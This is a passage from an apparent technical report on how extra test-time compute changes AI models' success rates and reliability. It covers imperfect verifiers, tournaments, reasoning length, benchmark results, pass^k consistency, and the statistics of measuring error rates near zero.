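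Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with real programs. They used the limited unit tests of two programming benchmarks as the checker and much more extensive tests to judge correctness. Programs that the checker accepted were more often wrong when a weaker model had written them. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested.

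The formula predicts that direction, because a lower p gives a lower ceiling even with the same f. But assuming one f for all tasks is too simple. Stroebl and colleagues found that a minority of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. They also point out that tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be harder, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong on harder tasks. When they subtracted a penalty for each wrong program delivered but nothing for compute, the best number of attempts was still often below ten. Their models date from 2024, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and would apply to any model.

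### Knockout tournaments

Chen, Pan and colleagues looked for a method that needs no outside checker and has no ceiling. In their knockout tournament, a model writes N candidate solutions, which are paired at random. The model compares each pair K times, and the candidate it prefers more often goes through to the next round. The last one left is the answer. A tournament takes at most (K + 1)N calls to the model.

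Their guarantee rests on two assumptions about the task. The model must have some chance of writing a correct solution, p_gen > 0. It must also do better than a coin toss when it compares a correct solution with an incorrect one, with a probability of at least p_comp > 0.5 for every such pair. If both hold, the probability of failure is at most

(1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂N⌉ × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²).

The first term bounds the chance that no candidate is correct. The second bounds the chance that a correct candidate loses in one of the ⌈log₂N⌉ rounds.

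The failure rate falls exponentially, but only if N and K both grow, and the number of calls is roughly their product. If p_gen is 0.2 and p_comp is 0.7, the formula guarantees 90% success with N = 15 candidates and K = 55 comparisons per pair, or about 840 calls. Guaranteeing 99% takes about 2,400 calls, and 99.9% about 4,600. N and K each grow roughly in proportion to the number of nines, so the number of calls grows roughly with the square of that number, and a tenfold increase in compute about triples the nines. These call counts are sufficient, but far fewer calls may be needed.

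Increasing only N, with K fixed, makes the error rate fall as a power law. When success is nearly certain, an error survives a round mainly when one wrong candidate meets a correct one and wins. If the comparisons pick the right winner 70% of the time, each round leaves about 60% of the errors. Adding a nine then takes four and a half more rounds, or about 23 times as many candidates. The number of nines grows linearly with log compute, as it does for repeated attempts on mixed tasks, but here on a single task.

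The assumption about comparisons is demanding, because one persuasive wrong solution that usually beats the correct ones is enough to violate it. Chen, Pan and colleagues also tested a league version, which picks the candidate with the best average record against several opponents. This version can tolerate some pairs where the model prefers the wrong solution, because its guarantee requires some correct solutions to have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one.

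On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the knockout method raised the accuracy of two combined models from 45% to 55% with 64 candidates, but accuracy levelled off well below 100%. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees success only on questions that meet its assumptions. The researchers then ran new tournaments on only the questions where the model seemed to compare solutions better than chance. Accuracy rose from 55% to 80% before levelling off again. They attribute the second plateau to errors in their estimates of p_comp. It is hard to know in advance which questions meet the assumptions. The researchers suggest that side-by-side comparison helps more with reasoning, where the model can spot a mistake, than with facts it never learned.

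### Longer reasoning

The simplest theory of longer reasoning treats it as a series of fresh attempts. If the reasoning is divided into blocks of equal length, and each block has the same probability q of solving a problem that is still unsolved, the chance of success after K blocks is 1 − (1 − q)^K. The same formula applies to K separate one-block attempts with a perfect checker, so one attempt of eight blocks is as likely to succeed as eight attempts of one block each. Under this theory, nines grow in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

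This leaves out partial progress. A model may have found the right idea by the end of a block and only need time to write out the proof, in which case starting again would waste the idea. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, therefore split the work into discovery, which is finding a strategy that works, and execution, which is turning it into a valid proof. In their main model, each block finds a strategy with probability α if the model doesn't have one yet. Let ε(j) be the chance of finishing the proof within j blocks of finding the strategy, counting the block in which the model finds it. The chance of success within K blocks is

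s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(i−1) × ε(K − i + 1), summed over i from 1 to K,

where i is the block of discovery. For example, let α be 0.2, and let the chance of a finished proof be 50% within one block of discovery, 80% within two and 100% within three. Success within a single block is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Someone who applied the simple model to that figure would predict 57% after eight blocks, but the formula gives 80%. Nines eventually grow in proportion to length here too, but each one costs about 10 blocks, where the simple model predicts 22.

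The best way to divide a budget depends on execution:

- If every strategy leads to a finished proof within its first block, the two models coincide, and one long attempt is as good as several short ones with the same total.
- If execution improves with time and discovery is very rare, one long attempt is best.
- If some strategies never lead to a proof however long the model works, and the others do so at once, long attempts have a ceiling and short ones are better.

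Hasan and colleagues tested the theory on 57 olympiad-level proof problems, 35 of them from 2026 competitions, with Muse Spark 1.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A block was 200,000 output tokens, and the longest attempts had eight blocks. They measured q from 24 one-block attempts per problem. To measure execution, they gave the model a valid strategy sketched in at most 25 words and recorded how long it took to finish the proof. They used these measurements to predict how many unaided runs would succeed at longer lengths, with three runs on each problem, or 171 per model.

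Opus often needed time for execution. Even with a sketch, it finished 113 of 171 proofs within one block and 153 within eight. The table gives the typical prediction error (root-mean-square, which weights large misses more heavily) in solved runs out of 171. The discovery-and-execution column uses a version that steadies the estimates by pooling information across problems.

| Model | One long attempt: simple model | One long attempt: discovery and execution | Two attempts: simple model | Two attempts: discovery and execution |
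|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.16 | 2.87 | 9.16 | 2.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.96 | 3.93 | 2.83 | 2.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.40 | 3.66 | 3.59 | 3.46 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.26 | 6.25 | 5.61 | 5.58 |

The gain for Opus is large, and pooling doesn't explain it, because the simple model did no better with pooling than without. GPT-5.5 finished 162 of 171 proofs within one block of receiving a sketch, so there was little execution time to model, and the simple model predicted GPT-5.5's long attempts better. This supports the theory, which says the two predictive models should agree when execution is fast.

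Muse is a counterexample. For four attempts of two blocks each, the theory predicted about 79 successes, but the researchers observed 93. Muse solved 35% in the first block of those attempts, compared with 27% in the one-block runs used for the forecast. The prompt stated the total budget, which may have changed how Muse worked, though the researchers didn't test this separately. The theory also assumes that a strategy is equally useful whenever the model finds it. A separate check used 71 Muse runs whose proofs were still failing after three blocks. Given the sketch at that point, Muse solved 17 of them in the next block, but it solved 34 within one block in the matching runs that had the sketch from the start.

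These results also measure coverage more than delivered answers, because a run counted as solved if its proof passed at any checkpoint, even if the model later replaced that proof with a wrong one. The curves therefore could not fall. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs, and a panel of olympiad medallists agreed with its verdict on 48 of 50 sampled proofs.

### The case for log-odds

In several of these derivations, the curve becomes a straight line when success is measured in nines. The argument for log-odds comes mainly from the theory of tests and competitions. Item response models, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, give each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty d. The log-odds of a correct answer are a(θ − d), where a describes how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates.

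Elo ratings, used in chess, have the same form. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). If draws are ignored, gaining 400 points always multiplies the odds of winning by ten, which adds 2.30 to the log-odds. This raises a 1% chance of winning to 9%, a 50% chance to 91%, or a 90% chance to 99%. These gains differ widely in percentage points, but they all come from the same improvement in rating, measured against three different opponents.

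If each tenfold increase in compute adds a constant amount to ability, the log-odds of success on a given task rise linearly with log compute, and success probability follows a logistic curve, a symmetrical S. Repeated attempts give exactly this curve when the tasks' single-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the odds of solving a randomly chosen task within k attempts are then k to 1.

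Some empirical evidence also supports this. Fogelson and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who fitted logistic curves to benchmark scores against compute, and Ho and colleagues (2025), who used an item response model to combine many benchmarks into one index, which correlated strongly with log compute. This evidence mostly concerns training compute. For test-time compute, Brown and colleagues found that coverage curves of models from the same family had similar slopes and differed mainly by a horizontal shift on a logarithmic axis. A better model therefore behaved much like a weaker one given a fixed multiple of the attempts, as expected if ability and log compute add up. Other S-shaped curves would also produce this pattern, so the finding doesn't favor log-odds over them.

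Fogelson and colleagues derive a different S-shaped curve. They suppose that an answer is correct only if the model gets each of T tokens right, and that its loss per token falls as a power of training compute C. Accuracy is then exp(−A·T·C^(−α)), where A and α are constants. This is a Gompertz curve, the same form that Brown and colleagues fitted to repeated attempts. Near 100%, nines and log-odds both gain a constant amount per tenfold increase in compute. Near zero, success falls faster as compute decreases than it does on a logistic curve, so log-odds no longer form a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Returns near 100% are also very low in this model. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times the training compute. At that rate, gaining a full nine, meaning a tenfold cut in error, would take about three million times the compute (own arithmetic).

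The table applies the formulas above to four of the earlier examples and gives their log-odds of success at three budgets.

| Method | 1 attempt | 11 attempts | 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task with p = 0.2, perfect checker | −1.39 | 2.36 | 22.5 |
| Tasks spread evenly, perfect checker | 0 | 2.40 | 4.62 |
| One task with p = 0.2, checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | −1.39 | 2.07 | 3.22 |
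| Voting, right 60% of the time on 80% of questions and 40% on the rest | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.31 |

Log-odds follow a straight line only for the evenly spread tasks. On a single task with a perfect checker, they rise at an increasing rate. With the imperfect checker they level off at 3.22, so a user who extrapolated from the first two budgets would greatly overestimate the gain from the next hundred attempts. With voting, log-odds still seem to be rising at 101 votes, but their limit is 1.39.

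An item response model can sometimes include a ceiling or a floor. Some include a guessing rate because guessing alone gives, say, 25% on a four-option test. Voting poses a more basic problem because it lowers the success rate on hard questions. In an item response model, more ability raises the chance of success on every question, whereas extra votes push that chance towards certainty on some questions and towards zero on others, so no single shift in ability can describe both effects.

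Even if every task follows its own logistic curve, averaging over tasks of different difficulty gives a flatter curve that is generally not logistic. Suppose half the tasks start at a 1% success probability and half at 99%, and the log-odds on every task rise by 2.30 per tenfold increase in compute. One tenfold increase then raises the average success probability from 50% to 54.5%, a gain of only 0.18 in log-odds.

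## What has extra compute bought in experiments?

With extra compute, a system can raise its benchmark average by solving new tasks, by solving tasks it already solved sometimes more reliably, or both. The table shows three invented systems whose averages each rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, with five independent runs per task (own arithmetic).

| What the extra compute changes | Tasks passed at least once in five runs | Tasks passed in all five runs |
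|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks go from never passed to always passed | 50 to 60 | 50 to 60 |
| On 60 tasks, success rises from 83% to 100%; the rest stay at zero | 60 to 60 | 24 to 60 |
| On all 100 tasks, success rises from 50% to 60% | 97 to 99 | 3 to 8 |

A curve of average success looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to run the same tasks repeatedly, as McFadyen and colleagues did with far larger compute budgets than usual.

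### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The comparison covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though no benchmark included all 12. Six models ran on the five main benchmarks: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. Those benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields). On each task, a model made five runs with feedback on whether its submissions were correct and five without.

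The researchers reused earlier runs, all with feedback, on two hacking benchmarks. Ten models attempted a set of 71 exercises in which the agent has to capture a hidden "flag", and five attempted The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

The setup was deliberately simple. When a run's working text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model replaced its earlier work with a summary and continued. A second, cheaper model checked for loops and ended the run if it classified three or more submissions in a row as the same answer.

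The researchers also estimated how many tokens published evaluations typically allow, using the top of the range where practice varies, and measured how much the success rate rose between that budget and their own cap. The last two columns below are this report's own calculations. The calculation of nines starts from the average success rate at the cap, which was between 42% and 67% on the four pass-or-fail benchmarks.

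| Benchmark | Tasks | Increase in token budget | Mean gain in points | Points per tenfold increase | Nines per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 | 0.04 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 | 0.12 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.11 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
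| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 | not pass-or-fail |

McFadyen and colleagues group TerminalBench with SWE-Bench Pro as benchmarks with little left to gain beyond typical budgets. The raw gains support that, and on SWE-Bench Pro the return was indeed small. But the budget on TerminalBench grew by only 37%, and its return per tenfold increase in budget is close to that of FrontierMath and higher than that of Humanity's Last Exam. A rate measured over such a small increase is a weak basis for extrapolation, though it is consistent with their other finding that all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the budget cap.

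Converting to nines doesn't change the order of the four pass-or-fail benchmarks, because their averages all lie in the middle of the range.

The paper doesn't define the figures after the ± sign. They probably describe the spread between the six models, in which case some models gained far more than 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and others hardly anything. The FrontierMath result is less reliable because it covers only 12 tasks, so solving one more on every run adds 8.3 points. The researchers also warn that the public problems may have been in newer models' training data.

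An earlier Microsoft study, *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), also found variation between tasks. Models trained to reason at length helped on every task it covered, but the benefit shrank as tasks became more complex. Token use varied widely even between models of similar accuracy.

### When a curve counts as flat

McFadyen and colleagues needed a rule for deciding whether a curve had levelled off. They took the gain over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

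g = (success at the cap − success at half the cap) / log10 2.

If g is below 1 percentage point, they count the curve as having reached a plateau.

By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the hacking exercises. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens.

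The threshold is set in percentage points, but a point removes a larger share of the errors at higher success rates. Going from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth of the errors and adds 0.009 nines, while going from 98% to 99% removes half and adds 0.30 nines (own arithmetic). A system that went from 98% to 98.9% with ten times the compute would count as flat, although it had cut its failures by almost half. Few curves in this experiment were high enough for that to matter. The most likely exception is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which levelled off at a high but not perfect score on The Last Ones, where the score is the share of the 32 steps completed.

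The rule is also very sensitive on small benchmarks. Each FrontierMath curve is based on 60 runs (12 tasks, five runs each). A single run that first succeeds in the second half of the budget gives g = 5.5, so a FrontierMath curve counts as flat only if no run first succeeds that late. On a pass-or-fail benchmark of 100 tasks with 500 runs, a curve still counts as flat with one such late success, but not with two (own arithmetic).

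A curve can also flatten because runs end before they use up their tokens. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens would not change those runs, though a different prompt or a fresh start might. McFadyen and colleagues describe weak returns as a property of their protocol that doesn't rule out larger gains under another one.

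### Which submission gets the credit

In all these curves, a run counts as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even one that the model later replaced. The choice of scoring rule makes a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The figures below are averages over the six models, partly calculated for this report from the published gains.

| Rule on Humanity's Last Exam | Success |
|---|---|
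| First submission only | about 24% |
| Any submission, model not told which are correct | about 33% |
| Any submission, model told after each one whether it is correct | about 50% |

A user without an answer key gets roughly the first figure, or a little more with a good way to choose among the submissions. The third figure applies when someone already has the answer. The researchers consider correctness feedback realistic for tasks with an outside check, such as runnable code or formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

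Resubmitting helped on every benchmark. Without feedback, the success rate rose from the first submission to the best one by 5.3 points on FrontierMath, 8.4 on TerminalBench, 9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, and 12.7 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench (with a pass mark applied to HealthBench's continuous scores). Scoring only the first submission would therefore lower the success rates by the same amounts.

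The researchers report in a footnote that scoring by the first or last submission lowered results most on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had it. The SWE-Bench Pro claim can only be true of last submissions, because 12.7 points of success there came after the first one. Their findings about longer runs and parallel runs held under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, a language model that picked among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

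Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The difference was much larger on Humanity's Last Exam, where models kept trying after learning they were wrong. They needed 13 submissions there to reach 90% of the total gain, compared with three on FrontierMath.

A language model marked the exam, and repeated guessing can inflate scores if the marker is lenient. The researchers therefore had two stronger models re-mark a sample of the answers. The original marker had accepted one of the 2,186 answers that both stronger models marked wrong. It had rejected 12% of the correct ones, so the exam scores are, if anything, too low.

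### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that each had a tenth of the token budget. They counted a task as passed if any run passed it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten short runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
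| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget into several runs starts to help at smaller budgets on the two question-and-answer benchmarks than on the three where the agent works with tools. An agent that needs two million tokens to find and fix a fault gains nothing from ten runs of one million, unless it sometimes gets lucky and finishes with fewer. The newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

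The comparison probably favors the ten short runs slightly. Nearly all unsuccessful long runs on Humanity's Last Exam stopped well before their budget ran out because the model was repeating itself, while each of the ten short runs started fresh. The ten short runs may therefore have used more tokens in total than the long run, even though both had the same budget.

The large gap on the exam is evidence of inconsistency, since further runs add nothing on questions that a model always or never passes.

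### Reach, efficiency and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues studied why newer models score higher by splitting the improvement into three parts: reach (tasks solved in at least two runs), reliability on those tasks, and efficiency (how many output tokens a successful run on them needs). For each benchmark, they regressed each part on the model's release date and the task's difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Efficiency (log10 of tokens) | Reliability |
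|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | +0.488 | −0.599 | +0.218 |
| TerminalBench | +0.248 | −0.174 | +0.146 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.035 | −0.092 | +0.102 |
| FrontierMath | +0.631 | −0.165 (not significant) | +0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.188 | +0.030 (not significant) | +0.223 |
| HealthBench | +0.097 | −0.294 | +0.009 (not significant) |

The regressions scale release dates so that the oldest and newest models on a benchmark are one unit apart. The first coefficient means the share of tasks within reach, on hacking exercises of average difficulty, was about 49 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest. An efficiency coefficient of −0.599 means the newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest, since 10^(−0.599) is about 0.25.

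Reach rose significantly on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. On the hacking exercises and FrontierMath, both gains were significantly larger on harder tasks. Token savings were less consistent across benchmarks. The comparison may understate them because newer models reach harder tasks, which need more tokens. On tasks within reach of every model, the savings remained on the four benchmarks where they had been significant. FrontierMath had too few such tasks to test this.

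These coefficients compare newer models with older ones, so they don't show what happens when the same model gets more compute. To show that, the researchers would need to repeat the split at each budget, such as one million and ten million tokens, counting the tasks the model passes in at least two runs and measuring how often it passes them. Their data would allow this because they recorded the token count at which each run first succeeded. They do report that newer models usually start to succeed with fewer tokens and, on the hacking exercises, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, then gain more from each tenfold increase.

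The line between reach and reliability also depends on the number of runs. With ten runs, a task the model passes 5% of the time has a 9% chance of counting as within reach, and one it passes 30% of the time has an 85% chance (own arithmetic). A model that goes from 5% to 30% on a task has become more reliable at something it could already do, but the improvement will usually be counted as a new task within reach.

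### Success on every run

Some uses require a system to succeed every time. τ-bench simulates customer service, with an agent that talks to a customer and changes database records, for instance to issue a refund or cancel a booking. Many customers will make the same request, so an agent that handles it correctly four times out of five will keep making costly mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* credits the 2024 work that introduced τ-bench with using pass^k to measure consistency.

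A score that requires every run to succeed can make the gain from extra compute look much larger. Suppose extra compute raises success on every task from 80% to 90%. The chance of four successes in four runs (pass^4) then rises from 41% to 66%, a gain of 25 points instead of 10. If success rises from 30% to 40%, pass^4 rises by less than 2 points. Pass^4 magnifies small gains when the success rate is above about 63% and shrinks them when it is lower. When extra compute turns tasks from never passed to always passed, pass^4 and average success rise by the same amount (own arithmetic).

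In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton University researchers tested whether agents' consistency has kept up with their accuracy. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. From τ-bench, they used the 26 of 50 airline tasks that had passed a check for errors. The other benchmark, GAIA, has 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

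They used these runs to calculate twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. They kept safety separate because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The contrast is partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, was already at least 0.84 for every agent and had little room to rise.

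Outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeed on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets close to 0. This suits the researchers' aim of measuring reliability independently of accuracy, but it differs from pass^k, which gives no credit for consistent failure.

The published figures allow a rough conversion. Let A be accuracy and C outcome consistency. With five runs per task, the chance that two different runs of the same task both succeed is

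A − 0.3125 × (1 − C).

Dividing by A gives the chance that a second run succeeds given that the first did. The table shows this for three of the tracker's agents, assuming that both published figures come from the same runs (own arithmetic).

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 63% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 72% |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 94% |

The least accurate agent is almost as consistent as the most accurate one, mainly because it fails so many tasks every time. When it does succeed at a task, it is much less likely than the most accurate agent to succeed again. In these figures, agents have become much more likely to repeat a success, while outcome consistency has improved very little. The researchers' conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy holds for their definition of reliability but is weaker for pass^k. Even so, a 94% chance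 of repeating a success once is far below what an unattended service needs.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger models' wider choice of solution paths, but it could also happen if the smaller models failed consistently.

The study didn't vary compute systematically. The closest it came was comparing reasoning models with other models. The reasoning models were generally more reliable, though their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy. The two kinds of model also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of test-time compute.

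### One success on an open problem

A mathematician with an open problem needs only one correct proof. After its internal model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, OpenAI published a chart of its models' success rate on the problem against test-time compute. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that the internal model solved the problem only half the time, even with the largest token budget.

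A 50% success rate is more than enough for finding a proof that can be checked, though it would be useless for an airline's booking agent. Two runs yield one proof on average, and seven independent runs find at least one with a probability of about 99%. Once one proof has passed its check, further successes add nothing.

The goal is to find the first proof with the least compute, and the number of nines is the natural scale for that, even though the success rates are low. Nines add up over independent attempts, so the best budget for a single run is the one that gives the most nines per token. A run with a 50% chance of success is worth 0.30 nines. A run with a tenth of the budget gives more nines per token if it is worth more than 0.030 nines, which corresponds to a success rate of 6.7%. Ten short runs at 7% each would find a proof 52% of the time, and ten at 3% only 26% of the time (own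 arithmetic). Both rates look like failure on an ordinary chart, but the difference between them determines whether ten short runs or one long run is more likely to find a proof.

This calculation leaves out the work of checking. Outside mathematicians checked this proof, and checking ten candidates could take them up to ten times as much work. If expert time is the scarce resource, a long run with a better chance of being right may be better even when short runs use fewer tokens.

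A small hint may also replace a great deal of compute. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Xiao Ma found soon after the announcement that GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint. This fits Hasan and colleagues' distinction between discovering a strategy and carrying it out, since discovery seems to have been the part that needed the most compute here.

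OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems and measured the 50% success rate on this one after the model had solved it. The rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the model solves open problems.

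## Can very high reliability be measured?

A system with a 99% success probability has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 independent trials. If it does, its observed error rate is zero, so its estimated nines and log-odds are both infinite, although the true values are 2 and 4.60. The estimated success probability, 100%, is off by only one percentage point (own arithmetic, as are all calculations in this section without a named source).

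An evaluator who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n trials, which is (1 − e)^n for an error rate of e and falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered.

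Showing two nines takes about 300 trials without a failure, three nines about 3,000 and five nines about 300,000. A single failure raises the requirement for three nines to about 4,700 trials. A system with exactly three nines has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and even one with four nines has only a 74% chance.

On a chart of failures against compute, a row of zeros at the largest budgets can make it look as if failures have stopped. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this the empty-tail artifact. In that study, the failure rate was one in a thousand, and all 30 groups of 50 trials had no failures, when about 28.5 such groups were expected by chance alone. The remedy is to check how many failures each point on the curve is based on.

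### Sampling error on the three scales

With n independent trials, the approximate standard errors are

- √(p(1 − p)/n) for success probability;
- √(p/((1 − p)n)) / ln 10 for the number of nines;
- 1/√(np(1 − p)) for log-odds.

The table gives them for 1,000 trials.

| True success probability | Standard error in points | In nines | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.58 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
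| 99% | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 99.9% | 0.10 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

As success probability rises, the estimate gets more precise in percentage points but less precise in log-odds and nines. The last row is only a rough guide, because the formulas work poorly when the expected number of failures is as low as one.

When success is nearly certain, the standard error in nines is about 0.43 divided by the square root of the number of failures, so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the evaluator has seen. Estimating nines to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 72 failures, which at three nines means about 72,000 trials. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth as large takes about ten million trials.

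Plain probability has the same problem. Suppose more compute raises a system's success rate from 99% to 99.5%, which halves the errors and adds 0.30 nines. With 1,000 trials at each budget, the gain is about 1.3 standard errors whether measured in percentage points or in nines, too small to distinguish reliably from no gain. Reaching two standard errors takes about 2,500 trials per budget. The score in points looks more precise only because an uncertainty of a third of a point seems small.

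### Corrections for a record without failures

The usual way to avoid infinite values is to add a small number, commonly a half or one, to the counts of both failures and successes before calculating the score. After 100 trials with no failures, adding a half gives 2.31 nines and adding one gives 2.01, so the choice of correction determines the result.

Both corrections also introduce a bias. The table shows the average estimate over many repetitions of a 100-trial test.

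| True nines | Average estimate, adding a half | Average estimate, adding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.26 | 1.98 |

If extra compute takes a system from two nines to three, the measured gain will average only 0.33 or 0.22 nines. A curve of corrected scores therefore flattens even when the real returns are constant, and the number of trials determines the score at which it flattens.

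A confidence interval is safer than a corrected point estimate, provided the method suits small counts. The textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, so it has zero width when every trial succeeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. At a true rate of 99%, they contain it only 63% of the time, mostly because many runs have no failures and the interval is then just the single point 100%.

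Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which still gives sensible results when the success rate is near 0 or 1. They consider the exact binomial interval valid but wider than necessary. An evaluator can calculate any of these for the error rate and then convert the endpoints into nines. For example, two failures in 1,000 trials give 2.7 nines, with an exact 95% interval from 2.1 to 3.6.

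### Runs of one task and runs of many

All these formulas assume independent trials, but most evaluations run a set of tasks several times each. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this as sampling at two levels, because the evaluator draws tasks from a population and then draws runs of each task. With Q tasks and R runs per task, the variance of the average success rate is

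σ_b²/Q + σ_w²/(QR),

where σ_b² is the variance of success probability between tasks and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same task. As *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes, more runs per task reduce only the within-task part.

Suppose an agent passes 100 tasks 30 times each without a failure. If every task in the population carries the same small risk of failure, these 3,000 clean trials show three nines of reliability. If the agent either always passes or always fails each task, the repeats add no information, and 100 clean tasks show only about 1.5 nines. If all 3,000 clean runs are of one task, they show three nines on that task but give almost no evidence about other tasks. Five runs per task, as McFadyen and colleagues used, can support an average over a benchmark, but five clean runs of a single task are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%.

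Failures with a shared cause make the interval too narrow at both levels. Repeated runs of one task may all depend on the same search service or the same version of the model. Different tasks may be based on the same text or require the same knowledge that the model lacks. If trials come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 30 groups of 100 runs and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, so a record with no failures shows roughly two nines instead of three.

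*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on two popular benchmarks, standard errors that allow for such groups could be more than three times the naive ones. Tripling the standard error is like losing eight-ninths of the questions. Bowyer and colleagues showed that the adjusted intervals are still too narrow when there is little data. The adjustment fails completely when there are no failures, because the data then can't show whether failures come in groups.

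Evaluators also have to decide which failures to count. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and discards runs that ended because of infrastructure problems, such as exhausted credit or a failed sandbox (the isolated computer on which the agent works). This makes sense for comparing agents, but for a customer these runs are still failures. If infrastructure problems end one run in 200, the service can't exceed 2.3 nines.

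### Wrong answer keys and broken tests

More trials don't help if the scoring is wrong. Let a be the share of correct answers that the scoring marks wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that it marks right. A system with true error rate e then has a measured error rate of

e(1 − b) + (1 − e)a.

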